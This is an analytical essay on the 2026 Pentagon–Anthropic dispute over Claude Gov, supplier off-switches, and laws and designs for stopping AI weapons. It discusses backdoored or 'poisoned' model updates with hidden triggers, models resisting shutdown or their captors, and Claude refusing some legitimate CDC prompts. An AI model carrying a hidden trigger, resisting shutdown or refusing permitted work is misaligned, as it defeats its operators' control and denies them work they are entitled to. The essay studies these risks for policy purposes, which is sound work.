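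The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic kept those two prohibitions but dropped most of its other restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

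On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

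Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Amodei's public position was that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

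The court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The company can't see the prompts, and a deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before it replaces the old one. The ban on autonomous warfare was only a contract term, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

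The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version of Claude.

Anthropic can switch off models that it hosts itself. According to Perez, the government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An army that depended on a hosted model could lose it the same way, even if the supplier didn't want to interfere.

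| What a supplier might do | Could Anthropic do it to the Pentagon? | What protects an army |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off or alter a running model | No | Running its own copy |
| Forbid a use by contract | Yes, but it couldn't see or block violations | Different terms or another supplier |
| Hide a flaw in a new version | Possibly, as could other suppliers | Testing, and keeping the old version |
| Stop supplying new versions | Yes, though it offered to help with a transition | A second supplier |

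### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that an army that depends on a model has to trust the supplier that trained it, even if the supplier has no remote switch. Training shapes how the model behaves, and tests may not reveal everything it has learned. If a hidden flaw affects one prompt in 10,000, testers who try 10,000 random prompts have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. They would almost certainly miss a flaw that appears only after one secret phrase. The army therefore has some reason to doubt a supplier that objects to lawful missions.

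A refusal could also cause trouble without sabotage. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nobody suggested malice. But soldiers in battle might not have time to wait for a fix. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a mission-critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

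Anthropic's best argument is that it openly refused two uses that it considered its model unready for. A supplier planning sabotage would do better to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet. Anthropic told the customer where it expected the model to fail, which an army should want to know before relying on it. If the government punishes suppliers for such warnings, it will probably get fewer of them.

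The government's conduct also makes its fear of sabotage hard to believe. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had considered forcing it to keep supplying Claude. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a possible contract and said "we are very close here". Agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos.

The evidence clearly supports Anthropic on the question of a live off switch. The worry about bad updates is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of large models and is a reason for precautions with all of them. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, proposes that the government itself be able to stop a mission-critical AI, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and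 keep working if the supplier leaves. Those powers would be equally useful if a supplier turned hostile or went bankrupt.

### Two courts and two designations

In her August order, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law Hegseth used is about an adversary who might "sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system, and she read it as covering secret acts, not open disagreement over a contract. Lin (2026) had said in her March injunction that the Pentagon could still move to other AI suppliers.

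A second designation remains in place. It rests on a different statute, so Anthropic had to challenge it separately in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges suggested at a hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could be enough to justify the designation. Those two judges formed the majority that rejected Anthropic's challenge on 25 September, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

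On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

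The two courts applied different laws and also differed in how far they trusted the government's judgement. Judges who demand proof that a supplier would sabotage a weapon may act too late. But if they accept distrust as enough, the government can remove almost any supplier that argues with it, including one that argues for keeping a human in control.

### A thief at the off switch

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave if someone takes control of them. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that its normal chain of command has broken down, for example because someone has stolen the model. Even then, it should generally not deceive people, sabotage their work, escape, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models,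 so a specialised military version might follow different rules.

Other developers also put human control first. Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, though the company had not yet used the draft in training (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of OpenAI's guidance, subject to human oversight and to limits the company sets.

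An army should accept a model that never resists shutdown, even by a thief, if the thief has only a copy. The army wants the stolen copy to refuse to work, so it loses nothing if the thief switches it off. A passive model is also better than one that fights its captors by its own methods, because nobody could correct a model that fights if it mistook its owners for thieves.

The rule is harder to accept if the thief has seized the only copy of the model, such as one that runs a city's air defences. The model wouldn't defend itself, so guards and locks would have to protect it. The rule would still allow some protection if the operator stops the model by sending it a signed order, because the software around it could check the signature and discard a forgery without the model resisting anyone. If the thief cuts the power instead, a signature check won't help, and a model that obeyed the rule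 would let him.

An army has a good reason to accept a rule that its AI may never resist being stopped. A model permitted to resist illegitimate commanders has to identify them, and an enemy can try to mislead it. It might also reach its own conclusion during a disputed election or an attempted coup. If the model may never resist, a mistake about who is in charge can't lead it to fight the people entitled to stop it.

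But becoming passive gives the enemy another way to stop the system, which is to fake a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real takeover happens in one mission in 1,000, while the enemy fakes a takeover in 3 per cent of missions. If each needless stop does 10 units of damage, the rule does an average of 0.3 units of damage per mission. It is worth having only if a thief's use of the working model would do more than 300 units of damage. That seems likely for a model that can launch missiles, but not for one that schedules lorries. For a missile system, the army might again prefer tracking without firing until a person has confirmed who is in command.

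These rules govern a model's behaviour, and a company can adopt them without promising that anyone will be able to stop the model. Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running.

### Laws on stopping AI

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

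A rule that every weapon must accept a recall signal would be hard to negotiate, because each army would worry that an enemy could jam or forge the signal. It would also be hard to check, since an army could show inspectors a drone with a radio and remove it before launch. Limits on how long a drone may fly and where it may attack would give an enemy no signal to forge. These limits would be just as hard to check, but an army would give up less by obeying them.

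In September 2026, the British government rejected calls for an AI "kill switch". The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the objection that American superintelligences would overrun Britain anyway. This is a serious argument against one country halting its AI industry alone, and any state in a race could reason similarly. It is not an argument against an army being able to stop its own weapons, because that ability doesn't depend on what other countries build.

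Perez examined forty laws, policies and other AI governance documents from around the world, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. The European Union's AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar for high-risk systems, but it excludes systems used only for military purposes. Perez thinks a complete law would have to settle what people can technically stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies using that authority, and whose knowledge counts. The Pentagon's directive deals mostly with the first of these questions, and the fight over Claude was largely about the second and third.

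Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI had caused harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, people usually lacked the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents, and the legal authority in cases involving harms such as fraud. The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how rarely people stop AI, because systems stopped before they do harm may never enter the database. The difference between kinds of harm is more useful, as it suggests that a law giving officers the right to stop a weapon would achieve little unless engineers also gave them a way to do it.

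Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working way to interrupt an AI agent at every point where people could halt it. He would also give public authorities an emergency power over the infrastructure that AI runs on, and give supervisors and independent evaluators access to the evidence they need. In case a stop fails, he wants backup channels and ways to limit the damage. He warns that lawmakers have to consider the risk of stopping too much as well as too little.

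In war, each added way to stop a weapon also gives the enemy another target. Suppose a weapon has three separate channels for stop orders. On each channel, the operator's order has a 90 per cent chance of getting through, and the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of sending a false one. Each side's chance of stopping the weapon depends on how many channels have to agree.

| Rule for stopping | Operator can stop the weapon | Enemy can stop the weapon |
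|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 90% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of three channels serves both purposes better than relying on one. But the calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, and one jammer could block three radios at once. A weapon would need different kinds of channel, such as a radio, a satellite link and a cable, which is easier to arrange for a missile battery than for a small drone.

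Perez also points out that laws on stopping AI barely cover when a system may start again. After the June order, Anthropic brought its models back in stages, and finished on 1 July after training a filter against the weakness that had worried the government. An army under attack couldn't wait nearly three weeks. If an officer could restart a battery within a minute of a forged order, the enemy would gain little by forging one, but the same officer could restart a battery that had stopped for good reason. A military rule therefore has to specify who may restart a system and what they must check first, as well as who may stop it.
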